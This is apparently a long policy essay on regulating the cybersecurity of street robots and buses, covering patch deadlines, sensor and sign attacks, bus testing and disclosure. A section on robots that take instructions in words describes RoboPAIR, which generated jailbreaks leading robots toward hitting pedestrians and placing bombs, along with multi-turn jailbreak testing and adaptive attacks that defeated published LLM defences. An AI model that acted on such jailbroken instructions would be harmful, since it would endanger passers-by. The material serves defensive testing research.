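Automatic updates can disable a fleet. On 19 July 2024 CrowdStrike, a security company, sent a faulty configuration file to Windows computers running its software. Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million machines crashed. CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but many computers could no longer start properly, and people had to repair them by hand. A similar mistake in a robot fleet could leave machines blocking crossings throughout a city.

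CrowdStrike made the damage much worse by sending the file to everyone at once. Suppose an operator of 1,000 robots updates ten first, 100 more six hours later, and the rest 12 hours after that. A fault that appears within six hours stops only ten robots, and if none appears, the whole fleet still has the patch within a day. A patching law should therefore leave time for staged release, even in an emergency. It should also cover configuration files, since CrowdStrike's failure did not involve a new version of the program.

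*To Patch or Not to Patch* (2025) reports that a security team's experience with one patch affects its later decisions, so slow or faulty patches damage the reputation of patching in general. If a maker rushes out poor updates to meet a deadline, its customers may delay installing later ones.

An attacker who hijacks the update channel can do more harm than an accidental fault, and signing alone does not make automatic updates safe. In the SolarWinds attack, which came to light in 2020, intruders inserted malicious code into network-management software before the company signed it. Up to 18,000 customers installed the altered update, which had a genuine signature.

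Makers can divide the power to release an update among several keys and keep some of them offline. Uptane, an update system designed for cars, does this, so someone who steals one key normally can't make a car install malicious software. Dividing the keys would not have stopped the SolarWinds attack, because the company itself signed the altered code. Building the program again from the same source on a separate computer and comparing the results could have revealed the change. These protections cost money, but leaving every robot unpatched for fear of hijacked updates would be worse, because attackers could exploit the original flaws for years.

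Safety certification can also delay a patch that changes an approved function. The US Food and Drug Administration avoids much of this delay for medical devices because it does not normally review changes made solely to strengthen security. A robot regulator could do the same for patches that do not affect how a robot moves. If a patch affects braking or steering, the maker could switch off the vulnerable feature or lower the robot's top speed until the regulator approves the full repair.

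### Do deadlines make people patch?

The best evidence comes from the US government, which orders its civilian agencies to fix flaws by set dates. These orders bind the organisations that install patches, so they are more relevant to a duty on fleet operators than to one on makers.

The first order, in 2015, gave agencies 30 days to fix critical flaws in systems exposed to the internet. Chris Krebs, then director of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), credited it with cutting the average patch time from 149 days to 20, according to FedScoop's *Why patch management now takes agencies 20 days instead of 149*. GAO's *DHS Directives Have Strengthened Federal Cybersecurity, but Improvements Are Needed* (2020), an audit by Congress's watchdog, found that agencies fixed about 2,500 of 3,600 flaws within the limit over four years. The share fixed on time reached 87% by 2017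 and later fell. Officials attributed the drop to a 35-day partial government shutdown.

The government checked these fixes with its own scans instead of relying on the agencies' word. GAO found weaker checks on some other orders. The drop from 149 days to 20 is large, but without a comparison group it is hard to know how much the deadline contributed.

A later order, CISA (2021), allows a better comparison. It created a public catalogue of flaws that attackers were already using and set federal agencies a deadline for fixing each one. Other organisations could see the same list and deadlines but had no duty to meet them. Edwards (2024), in *A Global View of the CISA KEV Catalog*, compared the two groups using internet scans by the security-ratings company Bitsight, which covered more than a million organisations.

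Organisations overall fixed only 40% of the listed flaws by the deadline. Federal agencies fixed 63% more of them on time than other organisations did, a difference of about 15 percentage points. Of the critical flaws with a one-week deadline, agencies fixed 53.6% on time and other organisations fixed 34.2%. Edwards used survival analysis to account for flaws that were still open when the study ended.

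The same study found that organisations took a median of 174 days to fix listed flaws and 621 days to fix others. This comparison deserves less weight because listed flaws tend to be more severe, and organisations tend to fix severe flaws sooner anyway. Among flaws of medium severity, listing made almost no difference.

The comparison with federal agencies is also limited, because Bitsight could detect only about a fifth of the vulnerabilities in the catalogue, and only in systems visible from the internet. It did not compare agencies before and after the order. Larger organisations patched faster in its data, so some of the agencies' lead may be due to their size and staffing.

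CISA's figures partly make up for the missing before-and-after comparison. SecurityWeek's *Faster Patching Pace Validates CISA's KEV Catalog Initiative* reports that the number of listed flaws left exposed for 45 days or more fell by 72% at federal agencies. It fell by 31% among local governments and operators of critical infrastructure, which the order did not bind. The difference suggests that the duty to patch added roughly 41 percentage points to the effect of publishing the list. That estimate is crude, because the groups may have started from different levels and the figures come from the agency that issued the order.

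The order did not penalise agencies that missed a deadline, according to SecurityWeek's *CISA Directs Federal Agencies to Prioritize Security Patches Based on Risk*. Agencies still had to report their progress, and they improved. A delivery company might respond less to reporting alone, since patching reduces its profits.

However, deadlines don't give organisations more engineers. Sistany cites figures from Verizon's annual security report showing that organisations fully fixed 38% of the catalogue's flaws in 2024 and 26% in 2025. The median time to a full fix rose from 32 to 43 days, while the number of instances to fix grew by 78%. Teams closed the cases they reached about as quickly as before, but they reached a smaller share of the total.

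CISA replaced the order in June 2026 with one that sorts flaws by risk. *CISA Orders Federal Civilian Agencies to Prioritize Vulnerability Patching by Risk* (Smith, 2026) reports that agencies have three days to patch when a system is exposed, attackers are using the flaw, the attack can be automated, and the flaw gives attackers full control. Tenable, which sells vulnerability-management software, counts 16 combinations of risk in the new order. The least urgent flaws can wait until the system's next major upgrade. In designated cases, CISA (2026) also requires agencies to check whether an attacker got in before the patch. Robot operators need the same check, because a program planted through UniPwn could stop a robot from accepting new firmware.

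Agencies have 180 days, until 7 December 2026, to meet the new deadlines, so there are no results yet. FedRAMP (2026), the programme that approves cloud services for federal use, told suppliers to adopt matching rules by the same date. A city could similarly set its suppliers a patching deadline when it buys robots or hires a company that runs them.

### Less time before an attack

A patch can help attackers as well as defenders. An attacker can compare the old software with the new to work out the flaw, then attack machines that do not yet have the fix. AI agents can now do much of this work. Details of the flaw may also leak, or someone else may find it, before any patch exists.

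Both dangers arose in October 2026 with two critical flaws in PHP, the programming language behind an estimated 70% of websites. Security researchers had found the flaws with the help of AI, and attackers could use them to run their own code on a server without logging in. PHP's developers released patches on 21 October, but *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) reports attempts as early as 17 October and mass activity soon after the release. SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* is less alarming about the following days. The two accounts may be compatible, since many attempts can produce few successful break-ins.

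A three-day deadline that started with the patch would not have stopped an attack on 17 October. Many site owners took their sites offline instead. *PHP2Shell* (Tsai, 2026) collects advice from the day of the release, including temporary settings to reduce the risk. In response to an earlier suggestion of this kind, a PHP core developer insisted that only patching or upgrading would work. Parking a robot fleet is the equivalent of taking a website offline, and it is safer if the operator has planned where the robots will go.

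InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026) describes operators spending the day working out whether they used PHP, where to get the patch and how to tell whether it had installed. A robot operator without a list of the software in each machine would face the same delay.

In December, Irei (2026) asked in *PHP2Shell postmortem* whether the industry had overreacted. The small number of confirmed break-ins could mean that the danger was exaggerated or that the rapid patching worked, and it is hard to tell which. But Fadilpašić (2026) reports in *Experts reveal another major PHP2Shell bug* that another PHP flaw did not get an emergency patch.

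The problem extends beyond PHP. When CISA issued its new order in June, it warned that AI could leave defenders even less time between the release of a patch and the first attacks.

Sistany describes tests that support this warning. In April 2026 Anthropic reported that its model Claude Mythos Preview could, when told to, find and exploit previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. In an independent evaluation, the UK AI Security Institute saw the model discover flaws on its own and carry out multi-stage attacks. However, the target networks were poorly defended, and the evaluation did not penalise the model for actions that would have alerted a defender. Anthropic also gave only a limited group access to the model, so the tests showed that AI could do this work, but not what it would cost an ordinary attacker.

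These findings do not establish how many days remain between disclosure and attack, which is hard to measure. *Exploited Before It Was Fixed?* (2026) used 3,756 records to date exploitation, but 2,401 were only catalogue listings, and a flaw may enter a catalogue days after the first attack. Only 875 came from sensors, such as decoy computers, that had detected an attack. The time available is probably shrinking, but a law that fixed one number today would rest on poor data and might soon be out of date.

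### When support ends

A delivery robot may work for eight or ten years, so a five-year patching duty that would suit many phones could end while the robot is still in use. Lawmakers can tie the support period to the machine's expected life, as the Cyber Resilience Act does, but some machines will outlast any estimate. The operator decides whether to keep a robot on the street after support ends, so the operator should have to retire it or pay someone competent to support it.

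Old software can be unsafe even with every patch installed. Maurushat and Nguyen describe an attack on AAPT, an Australian telecoms company, through a seven-year-old version of a web program. That version was fully patched, but newer ones had security features that might have prevented the attack. A robot whose computer is too old to run modern encryption could be vulnerable in the same way, and replacing the computer may cost more than the robot is worth.

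A maker may also close before the support period ends. Embodied, which made a children's robot called Moxie, announced in late 2024 that it was shutting down and that the robots would stop working without its servers. It later released software that let owners run the robot from their own computers. A machine in a public place that suddenly lost its server could also lose its stop command and any way to receive patches.

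Makers could deposit their source code, build tools and signing keys with a third party, which would release them to a successor if the company failed. The deposit would need strong protection, since anyone who stole the keys could send every robot an update it would accept as genuine. A successor would also need engineers and money. A regulator could require the maker to post a bond or buy insurance to pay for patches, although a start-up would find this harder than a large company would. If nobody takes over and a serious flaw appears that the operator can't fix, the operator should withdraw the robots.

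### Weaknesses that move when the model changes

Patch deadlines are harder to apply to perception models, because retraining a model to resist one attack can leave it vulnerable to similar ones. Suppose the patterned coat described earlier fools the robot in 40 of 100 trials. After retraining, that coat fools it in only three, but a new pattern fools it in 35. The maker has dealt with the reported attack, but the robot is almost as easy to fool as before. A rule that tests only the original attack would count this as a repair.

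Musser and colleagues add that a company may adapt one central model separately for many devices, so a fix for one version may not work on the others. They recommend deciding in advance when to take a vulnerable system or feature offline and when to keep it running with other protections. For the robot, those protections might include a second type of sensor, a lower speed near people, or a ban on routes where a mistake would be most dangerous.

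The law could require the maker to reduce the danger by a set date instead of requiring a perfect model. Evidence would include results against old and new patterns, and tests of whether the whole robot still stops in time. Sistany proposes that companies report such partial measures separately from fixed flaws. This would help operators, who need to know that the weakness is still there when they decide where to send the robot.

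### Choosing a rule

The choice among possible rules depends on the flaw. Three flaws in the delivery robot show how differently each rule would work:

| Rule | Forged command that attackers already use | Flaw that requires opening the robot's case | Patterned coat that fools the camera model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days for every flaw | Far too slow | Possible, but takes engineers from urgent work | May encourage hurried retraining |
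| "Without delay" | Could mean hours, but the maker may disagree | Could reasonably mean the next routine update | Unclear when the maker has done enough |
| Deadlines by severity | A few days | Next routine update | Works if the score reflects danger on the street |
| Withdrawal if no fix exists | Robots park until someone fixes it | Usually excessive | Sensible if the robot could hit someone |

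A single deadline for all patches is easy to enforce but treats very different dangers alike. According to *I Can't Patch My OT Systems!*, makers and researchers disclose more than 40,000 flaws a year, but only about 200 are confirmed to be under active attack. The monthly updates that Maurushat and Nguyen propose have a similar weakness, since a month is too long when attackers are using a flaw, and an update with nothing urgent in it still carries some risk. The Cyber Resilience Act's wording, "without delay", adapts better to each case but allows the kind of argument that Samsung won.

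Setting patch deadlines by severity seems the best starting point, and the American results suggest that deadlines change behaviour. But the American criteria would need adjusting for robots. A flaw that attackers can reach only by Bluetooth might look low-risk in an office computer because it is not exposed to the internet, but everyone who passes a robot on a busy pavement is close enough to reach it. A wormable Bluetooth flaw in such a robot therefore belongs in the most urgent group.

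Ranking repairs by severity score can also leave the worst design mistakes until last. Sistany argues that teams tend to make easy repairs first and defer flaws that affect the whole design, which are often the most valuable to attackers. Replacing an encryption key shared by every robot, for example, may require new software on the robots, the server and the owner's phone at the same time. Makers should be allowed more time for such a repair only if they reduce the danger in the meantime.

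The law must also specify when the maker's time to patch begins. If it begins when the maker discovers a flaw, the maker can delay it by looking less carefully. Sistany notes that the new federal order avoids much of this problem because agencies must already send their scan results to a central dashboard. Robot makers have no equivalent. Their time could instead begin with a dated report from someone outside the company or with the first known attack. The operator needs a separate deadline that begins when the patch becomes available, so that neither party can use up the other's time.

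Withdrawal is the only one of these rules that protects passers-by when no patch exists. It should apply when an attacker could plausibly take control of the robot's movement or make it injure someone, and it should be as narrow as the danger allows. Switching off Bluetooth may be enough for one flaw, while another may require keeping the robots away from schools or parking the whole fleet. An automatic ban after every published flaw would go too far, because anyone who published a new one could shut down a delivery service, including one that carries medicine.

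## Should adversarial testing be mandatory, and what can a test show?

A duty to patch only helps once somebody knows about a flaw. As the Jeep case showed, a test can find the flaw and the maker can still be slow to fix it, so a legal duty to test would need a duty to deal with the findings. It would also have to define the test, because "adversarial testing" covers at least four kinds of work:

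| Kind of test | What the testers attack | Who usually does it | What a pass means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penetration test | Software, radio links, fleet servers and updates | The maker's security staff or a hired firm | These testers found no way in during the time they had |
| Sensor attack | Cameras, lidar, radar and positioning receivers | Mostly university laboratories | The machine stayed safe against that equipment, at those distances and speeds |
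| Attack on learned perception | The model that identifies objects | University teams and makers' own engineers | Those patterns did not cause a dangerous action |
| Attempt to make a robot obey an outsider | The language model that turns instructions into actions | Specialist testers, often with automated tools | The robot refused those requests in those wordings |

### Penetration tests of software and networks

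A penetration tester lists every connection a machine has, tries to get in through each, and then checks what else can be reached from the ones that work. On the delivery robot, the tester might get into the program that plays the greeting and try to reach the motors from there.

ThaiCERT's *Smart Bus Vulnerabilities Expose Risk of Remote Tracking, Control, and Surveillance* (2025), a notice from Thailand's computer emergency team, describes security flaws that two Taiwanese researchers found after noticing that some buses offered free Wi-Fi. The router that served the passengers also carried data for the driver-assistance system. The flaws could have let an attacker track the buses, watch people inside them or control some of their systems.

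Like most penetration test findings, this one is specific and has an obvious repair, separating the two networks. A second tester can check the repair in an afternoon. Penetration tests are therefore the easiest of the four to require by law.

### False signals to the sensors

Sensor attacks need special equipment, and researchers disagree about how practical they are outside a laboratory. *SLAMSpoof* (2025) describes a laser attack on the software that works out a vehicle's position by comparing lidar measurements with a map. The researchers first calculated where along a route this comparison was easiest to disrupt, then aimed the laser from there. In experiments on real ground vehicles, they caused position errors of more than 4.2 metres in all three popular programs they tested. An error that large is wider than a typical traffic lane and could put a delivery robot in the road.

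*Anywhere, Any-Stymie* (2026) is more sceptical about attacks from outside the sensor. The attacker has to aim precisely, match the timing of the lidar's scan and keep the laser on the sensor, which is hard when the vehicle is moving. But in 2025 a team from Keio University and the University of California, Irvine, overcame much of this difficulty with equipment that tracked the vehicle and aimed itself. Against a car driving at 60 km/h, their attack made objects disappear from the lidar data with a success rate of at least 96%. A regulator that had excluded such attacks from its test as impractical in 2024 would have needed to change the test a year later.

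Hiding an object from one sensor does not necessarily cause a crash. *SoK* (2025), a review ("SoK" is short for "systematization of knowledge"), traces each known attack through the vehicle's software to its physical result. A hidden object leads to a collision only if the attacker keeps up the interference and the vehicle relies mainly on lidar when it combines data from its sensors. A vehicle that gives the camera more weight might still brake.

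Attackers can try to deceive both the camera and the lidar. *Cross-Modal Phantom* (2026) combines false camera images with false lidar signals so that both sensors detect the same nonexistent object. This weakens the protection that comes from checking one sensor against another. Radar can be attacked too. *SoK* (2026), a review, lists successful attacks on it, including one that used objects covered in metal foil. A vehicle could pass laboratory tests of each sensor separately and still fail against a combined attack.

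### Altered signs on commercial cars

Most research on misleading road signs uses models that academics can download. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tried the same attacks on cars that people can buy in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*. They drove four recent cars from leading brands in the United States past altered signs at 5 mph on the roof of a car park. Two of the cars recognised stop signs and three recognised 25 mph speed limits.

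The team reproduced the three published attacks that seemed most likely to work on an unfamiliar system. Each attack relies on a substitute model, because the attacker can't see the one in the car. The team designed stickers against two substitutes and tried each combination three times. Of 30 combinations, 28 never hid the sign from the car. The other two hid a stop sign from one car model every time. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers.

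The laboratory results did not predict which attack would work best on the cars. The attack with the highest published success rate on unfamiliar models, 89.8%, failed on every car, while one with a rate of 18.9% was one of the two that always worked.

Wang and colleagues think that one reason for the low overall rate is memory. Three of the four cars remembered a sign for at least a minute after it disappeared, until they had driven past its position. Suppose a car has n separate chances to recognise a sign, and a sticker defeats each one with probability p. If the chances are independent, then

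probability of hiding a real sign = pⁿ

probability of creating a false sign = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If a sticker has a 90% chance of fooling the car on each reading, and the car gets ten readings, the sticker hides a real sign only 35% of the time, because the car remembers a sign after detecting it once. For the same reason, a false sign is almost certain to fool the car. Wang and colleagues calculate that some attacks with published success rates of roughly 50% to 90% would hide a sign from such a car at most 6.6% of the time, even if the attacker knew the model completely.

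Memory can't be the whole explanation, though, because the one car without it resisted every attack, and the car that missed the stop signs had it. These were also driver-assistance systems that display signs to a human driver, so the results don't transfer directly to driverless taxis. But they do show why a mandatory test has to use the finished machine. An earlier paper, *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019), demonstrated attacks that consistently fooled one commercial system in real driving, but nobody could tell from one car how far that result applied to others.

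Recent studies of complete driving systems report similar results. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) cites attacks that made a detector miss its object more than 70% of the time but did not change how the vehicle drove, because its tracking and planning software compensated. *Attacking Autonomous Driving Agents with Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) compared attacks on three driving programs in a simulator. Patterns designed to stop a vehicle often worked on more than one program, while patterns with other goals, such as steering it, needed more tailoring. An examiner with little time should therefore test for false stops first, since one pattern could strand machines from several makers.

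Testers also have to decide what counts as a failure. *Beyond Crash* (2026) describes an attack in which one vehicle drives ahead of another and displays changing patterns on its rear to lead the second vehicle to a destination the attacker has chosen. The researchers tested the attack in simulation and with small model cars indoors, using a phone as the screen. They asked whether the second vehicle still appeared to drive normally during the attack. A vehicle led to the wrong place without crashing, perhaps with a passenger inside, would pass a test that counted only collisions.

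### Robots that take instructions in words

A jailbreak is an input that gets a language model past its own safety rules. With a chatbot, the result is usually harmful text, but a robot may carry out a harmful instruction. In 2024 researchers at the University of Pennsylvania built RoboPAIR, a program that writes jailbreaks for robots automatically. One language model writes a request, another judges the robot's reply, and the program tries again with a revised request. It also checks that the reply contains commands the robot can carry out.

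Researchers tried the RoboPAIR attack on a driving model from Nvidia (with full access), a wheeled robot that used GPT-4o to plan (with partial access), and a Unitree Go2 robot dog (with only an ordinary user's access). It succeeded with all three, on tasks that included hitting pedestrians and finding a place to put a bomb. The models in those robots are now old, so the experiment provides little evidence of how often a current robot would obey. It does show that checking whether a robot refuses a plainly worded request is a poor test.

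*AVISE* (Lempinen, Kemppainen and Raesalmi, 2026) tested nine newer language models, but no robots, and found all nine vulnerable to varying degrees. Its free testing framework ran 25 conversations in which another language model hid a harmful purpose over several turns, adapting its wording as it went. A separate model judged whether each attack had succeeded and was right 92% of the time, so a person should check the results before a maker or regulator relies on them.

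For a street robot, it is more useful for the examiner to assume that a stranger has already jailbroken the language model and test what the rest of the robot allows. If separate software limits the robot's speed near people and prevents anyone from switching off collision detection, the robot may remain reasonably safe even after a jailbreak. Testing that software can give a firmer result than any number of jailbreak attempts, because the examiner can inspect which commands it accepts.

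### What a pass leaves open

A few failed attacks say surprisingly little, even about the attack that failed. If an attack fails in every one of n independent trials, the highest success rate still consistent with that result, at 95% confidence, is

1 − 0.05^(1/n).

If an attack fails in all three trials, the number Wang and colleagues were able to run for each combination, the 95% upper confidence limit on its success rate is still 63%. Lowering that limit to 1% takes about 300 trials without a success. Even at a 1% success rate, a pattern that 1,000 robots each pass once a day would succeed about ten times a day. Lempinen and colleagues also note that language models can answer the same question differently each time, so a single run may mislead.

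Repeating a test with one pattern doesn't show how a system will handle patterns nobody tried. A black-and-white sticker of only 100 by 100 squares has 2^10,000 possible designs, a number with more than 3,000 digits. Testers can search these designs intelligently, as attackers do, but they can't try them all.

Attackers can also adapt to a defence once they know about it. Curran and colleagues describe a defence that looks for the "shadow" an object leaves in lidar data after an attacker removes the object. An attacker who knows this can try to fill in the shadow with another false signal, so a test that used only the original attack would overstate how well the defence works. In 2025, researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several universities tested 12 published defences for language models, most of which had reportedly stopped almost all attacks. When the researchers designed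 attacks for each defence, those attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences.

A flaw can also lie dormant throughout the test. *Anywhere, Any-Stymie* examines malware that sits inside the lidar and does nothing until someone sends it a signal after the vehicle is in use. The sensor would behave normally during the test, and probably only an inspection of its internal software or supply chain would reveal the malware.

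Testing is still useful because one successful attack proves that a weakness exists, which the maker can then address. A testing law should treat the findings as the main result and a pass as much weaker evidence.

### Ruter's buses in a mine

In 2025 Ruter, the Oslo region's public transport company, examined the connections of two electric buses in a disused mine. One was a new bus from the Chinese maker Yutong and the other a three-year-old bus from the Dutch maker VDL. Fortune (2025) reports that the rock blocked external signals, so the testers could isolate the buses' own communications. Both buses need human drivers, but a driverless bus would have the same kinds of connection and depend on them more.

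Ruter's *We have conducted a comprehensive safety test of electric buses* reports that Yutong could reach its bus over the mobile network, through a Romanian SIM card, to update software and diagnose faults. That access extended to the control system for the battery and power supply, so in theory Yutong could stop the bus. The cameras had no internet connection. Experts also found vulnerabilities in a software-update platform that Yutong and other companies used, and the platform's provider fixed them.

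The VDL bus could not receive updates over the air, which removed this risk but also prevented VDL from patching it remotely. One bus was three years older than the other, so the comparison is weak evidence about Chinese and European makers in general.

Yutong disputed the conclusion and called remote control "technically impossible", according to Sustainable Bus' *Yutong responds to cybersecurity allegations*. It said it sent updates only with the operator's approval, and that these affected comfort, display and diagnostic functions but not the vehicle's controls. Ruter did not report stopping a bus remotely. The test established that there was a connection to the power system, but the published account doesn't show how much someone could do with it.

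Even so, the test found something that the operator had not learned from the approval process. Breivik and Tjomsland (2026), in *ITS Norway mener*, write that the buses bought so far had met all the authorities' requirements, which dated from a time when people took trust in suppliers for granted. Tjomsland belongs to the project behind the bus test. The connection was a normal feature, not a programming mistake that a maker would patch, and whether it was acceptable depended on who controlled it.

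Ruter began installing a barrier that could cut the bus off from the outside world or delay incoming updates for inspection. This was fairly easy because the bus had only one route between the internet and its critical systems. Ruter warned that later generations of buses, with more driver assistance, would be harder to isolate.

### What authorities did with the result

News of the result spread quickly, but most authorities responded with written reviews. By November 2025 Movia, the transit company that serves Copenhagen, was reviewing its own and its operators' risk assessments, including the risk that someone could deactivate buses remotely (Københavns Kommune, *Opdateret faktanotat fra Movia om kinesiske elbusser*, 2025). The review by the consultancy EY, which Movia published in September 2026, found no documented reason to treat Chinese buses as a greater security risk than others.

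EconoTimes' *Yutong Overseas Bus Sales Rise 22.49% as Buyers Review Security* explains that EY worked from questionnaires and documents and did not test a bus. Yutong scored 100% for documented compliance on software updates. That score shows the paperwork was in order but can't settle the disagreement between Ruter and Yutong. Movia still decided to seek clearer contract terms on remote access, updates and incident reports. Hemmer-Hansen (2026), in *Norske forskere kørte en kinesisk elbus ind i en nedlagt mine*, links the Norwegian test to Movia's plan to tighten security.

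According to RSIS (2026), Singapore's acting transport minister told parliament in January 2026 that only authorised staff, on site and with a wired connection, could update a public bus. The ministry was relying partly on the makers' assurances, but it had also ordered independent technical assessments. In *Buses*, a written record of a parliamentary answer from March, British transport minister Lightwood (2026) said that officials were investigating the reports from Norway.

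In May 2026 Norway's transport ministry told the national roads authority to study the weaknesses of modern buses and carry out more physical tests if they seemed useful. In its instructions, Samferdselsdepartementet's *Supplerende tildelingsbrev nr. 10 oppdrag nr.18* (2026), the ministry also asked whether buses can run for long periods without a network connection. The results are due by 1 February 2027, more than a year after Ruter published its findings.

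Commentators suggested that operators could solve the problem by removing the SIM card, but Breivik and Tjomsland replied that the 2025 test had never demonstrated this. The testers had only proposed isolating the communications unit, an idea they planned to examine in autumn 2026. A bus can also have Wi-Fi, Bluetooth and a hidden electronic SIM, so removing one card may leave other ways in.

In its consultation paper *Forslag til endring i forskrift om utslippskrav til kjøretøy ved offentlig anskaffelse* (August 2026), Samferdselsdepartementet accepts that these weaknesses can affect any modern bus, wherever it comes from. The ministry thinks Chinese actors are unlikely to attack their own brands directly, but it is concerned about a fleet that depends on a few suppliers. It also notes that county governments can already write security requirements into bus contracts but rarely do. A test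 by one large operator will not protect passengers elsewhere if smaller buyers don't use the results.

### Who should do the testing?

A maker's own engineers are the cheapest testers. They can read the source code, try attacks on every new version and ask a colleague how an unfamiliar component works. They also have a reason to stop looking, because finding a flaw that is expensive to fix could delay a launch. The Cyber Resilience Act will require regular security tests but mostly let robot makers do them, so an authority may receive similar descriptions of careful and careless tests.

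Accredited laboratories are more independent, although the maker normally chooses and pays them. Bannour, Cassou-Mounat and colleagues, in *Cybersecurity Objectives for Autonomous Vehicle Systems*, designed a scheme of this type for automated road transport in France. They argue for fixed security requirements for common components, because results can't be compared if evaluators invent a separate test for every design. Riskier components get a more demanding evaluation. The whole system also needs to be evaluated, since secure parts can combine into an insecure system.

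A laboratory can examine all the connections of a sensor or communication unit in a reasonable time, but not those of a control centre with hundreds of computers whose software changes every day. Bannour and colleagues therefore recommend a general security audit for control centres instead. This is sensible, but the EY review shows that an audit can miss problems when nobody examines the machine itself. For a robot fleet, the auditor should at least try to send an unauthorised command from the server to a robot in a closed yard.

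An authority that did the tests itself would not depend on makers for business. If its inspectors bought the robots under a cover identity, as the Cyber Resilience Act allows, the maker couldn't supply specially prepared ones. But getting the necessary expertise is difficult. Norway's roads authority first needed a preliminary project to learn how to detect what data flow to and from a vehicle. Under UN Regulation 155, authorities do test vehicles, but mainly to confirm the protections the maker has documented.

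Since January 2025, European financial law has required banks and other firms that the authorities select to undergo realistic attacks on their live systems at least every three years. A firm may sometimes use its own testers, but it must use outside testers for at least every third test. Robot regulators could adopt a similar compromise, which would be useful. The maker would test every version, an outside laboratory would test machines that could seriously injure someone, and the authority would check a few samples itself. Regulators should not copy the attacks on live systems, because a robot that fails such a test on a busy pavement could hurt someone.

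A laboratory should test robots in two ways. A fixed set of known attacks would allow fair comparisons and catch old mistakes, such as a key shared by every robot. But makers would soon learn to pass these tests, so the testers also need several days to try any attack they like, with full knowledge of the robot's defences.

### Testing again and publishing the results

An update can invalidate earlier test results, but a full laboratory test after every update would delay urgent patches. The amount of retesting should depend on what has changed. New text in the robot's greeting needs only the automated checks. A new perception model needs to be retested with misleading patterns and physical braking tests, and a new way to send driving commands needs another penetration test. If a patch is urgent, the maker could release it after the basic safety checks and complete the adversarial tests afterwards.

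A new attack, such as the self-aiming laser, can also make a test result out of date even if the software hasn't changed. Certificates should therefore expire, and the authority should be able to bring the expiry date forward when researchers publish a serious new type of attack.

Cities and passengers need some test results to judge whether a system is secure, but publishing everything at once would help attackers. Wang and colleagues did not name the car model that missed the stop signs, partly because of their agreement with the companies. Withholding the name gave the maker a chance to respond, but drivers still can't find out whether their own cars are affected.

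A public summary could state which software version the laboratory tested, who did the work, how many days they spent and how many serious weaknesses remain. The technical details could follow once the weaknesses are repaired. The US Food and Drug Administration asks makers of connected medical devices for similar information about their penetration tests, including how independent the testers were, though the reports go to the regulator, not the public. A single score or star rating would be easier to read but would make the result look more permanent than it is.

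### Tools, costs and small makers

Makers can use existing tools for some of their tests. AVISE is free and repeats the same test as many times as the user chooses. Lempinen and colleagues compare it with other tools, including garak and PyRIT for language models and the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox for a wider range of AI systems. They note that garak relies heavily on fixed sets of attacks and that the toolbox takes considerable expertise to use. These programs mostly examine models and their outputs, so a robot maker still has to test how a bad output affects the brakes and motors.

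Prices for a full adversarial test of a street robot are hard to find, partly because no standard test exists. France's basic security certificate for computer products (CSPN) gives a rough idea of what a limited test might cost. It allows the laboratory a fixed amount of work, typically 25 working days, or 35 if the product uses cryptography. At an assumed €1,000 a day, 35 days would cost €35,000. That is €7 per robot for a maker that sells 5,000 and €700 for one that sells 50. Lidar attacks, road tests and repairs would cost extra.

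A time limit on testing keeps the cost predictable, but testers then spend less time on each component of a complicated robot. The law could base the number of days on how much harm the machine could do. A slow robot that weighs 10 kilograms may need only a short external test of its radio links and stop command, while a driverless bus justifies months of work.

Small makers could also share costs. If several bought the same communication unit, one laboratory could test it for all of them, and each maker would then pay only to test how the unit works inside its own robot. Public test sites could lend lasers and other equipment that a company might need only one week a year. A city could let a start-up run a few slow, supervised robots before paying for the full outside test, if it had already done the basic penetration tests. An exemption based only on company size would be a mistake, because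 a small firm's robot can injure a pedestrian as badly as a large firm's.

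## Should makers be obliged to work with outside security researchers?

Andreas Makris, Kevin Finisterre and Olivier Laflamme found security flaws in Unitree's robots without being hired to test them. Owners learned of the flaws because the researchers published their findings. A law could require makers to work with outside researchers, but it would have to settle what each side owes the other.

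### From a private report to publication

In coordinated vulnerability disclosure, a researcher reports a flaw privately to the maker and publishes it once a fix exists or an agreed time has passed. Under NextJenSecurity's *Accepted Practices for Good-Faith Security Research* (2026), a researcher who finds that the delivery robot accepts forged driving commands should confirm the flaw, keep a record of what she did, and send the maker a confidential report with every step needed to reproduce it. If she already has a publication date in mind, she should include it.

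The maker acknowledges the report, reproduces the flaw and works on a patch while agreeing on a publication date with the researcher. When the patch is ready, the maker tells owners which versions are affected. The researcher then publishes her account, perhaps leaving out details that would mainly help attackers. If the maker never answers, she can ask a national computer emergency team to step in. If criminals are already using the flaw, everyone has to move faster.

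Most disagreements are about when to publish a flaw. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, normally gives makers 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing it, while the CERT Coordination Center in the United States gives 45. Too short a deadline can leave owners with a published flaw and no patch, but without a deadline the maker can put off the repair indefinitely.

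Some robot makers have set their own targets for handling vulnerability reports. In its *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* (2026), the Chinese humanoid robot maker AgiBot aims to acknowledge a report within five business days, assess it within ten and, where feasible, offer a fix or an interim measure within 90 days. But AgiBot also expects to agree on any publication with the researcher, and it sets no date after which the researcher may publish without its agreement.

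### Accepting reports, acting on them and not suing

A duty to work with researchers could mean three things. The least demanding is a duty to accept reports, which requires a public contact address and someone to read what arrives. The Cyber Resilience Act will require this from December 2027, and several robot makers already do it. AgiBot also takes reports by telephone, which could help a pedestrian who notices that a certain poster stops every passing robot but couldn't write a technical report.

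A duty to act within a set time is harder to write because repairs differ widely. Makers also receive bad reports. In January 2026 the developers of curl, a free program for transferring data, stopped paying for reports because people had sent them too many worthless ones written with AI. AI models have since become much better at finding real flaws, so a small maker may soon receive more correct reports than it can handle. The law could reasonably set one deadline for answering and assessing every report, and let the deadline for repairs depend on the danger.

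The third duty is not to sue good-faith researchers or report them to the police. AgiBot promises this to anyone who follows its policy, and so does Yarbo, a maker of yard robots, in its *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* (2026). Such a promise binds only the company that makes it. The robot's chip supplier could still sue, and a prosecutor could still bring charges, so only legislation can offer full protection.

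### Unitree in 2025 and 2026

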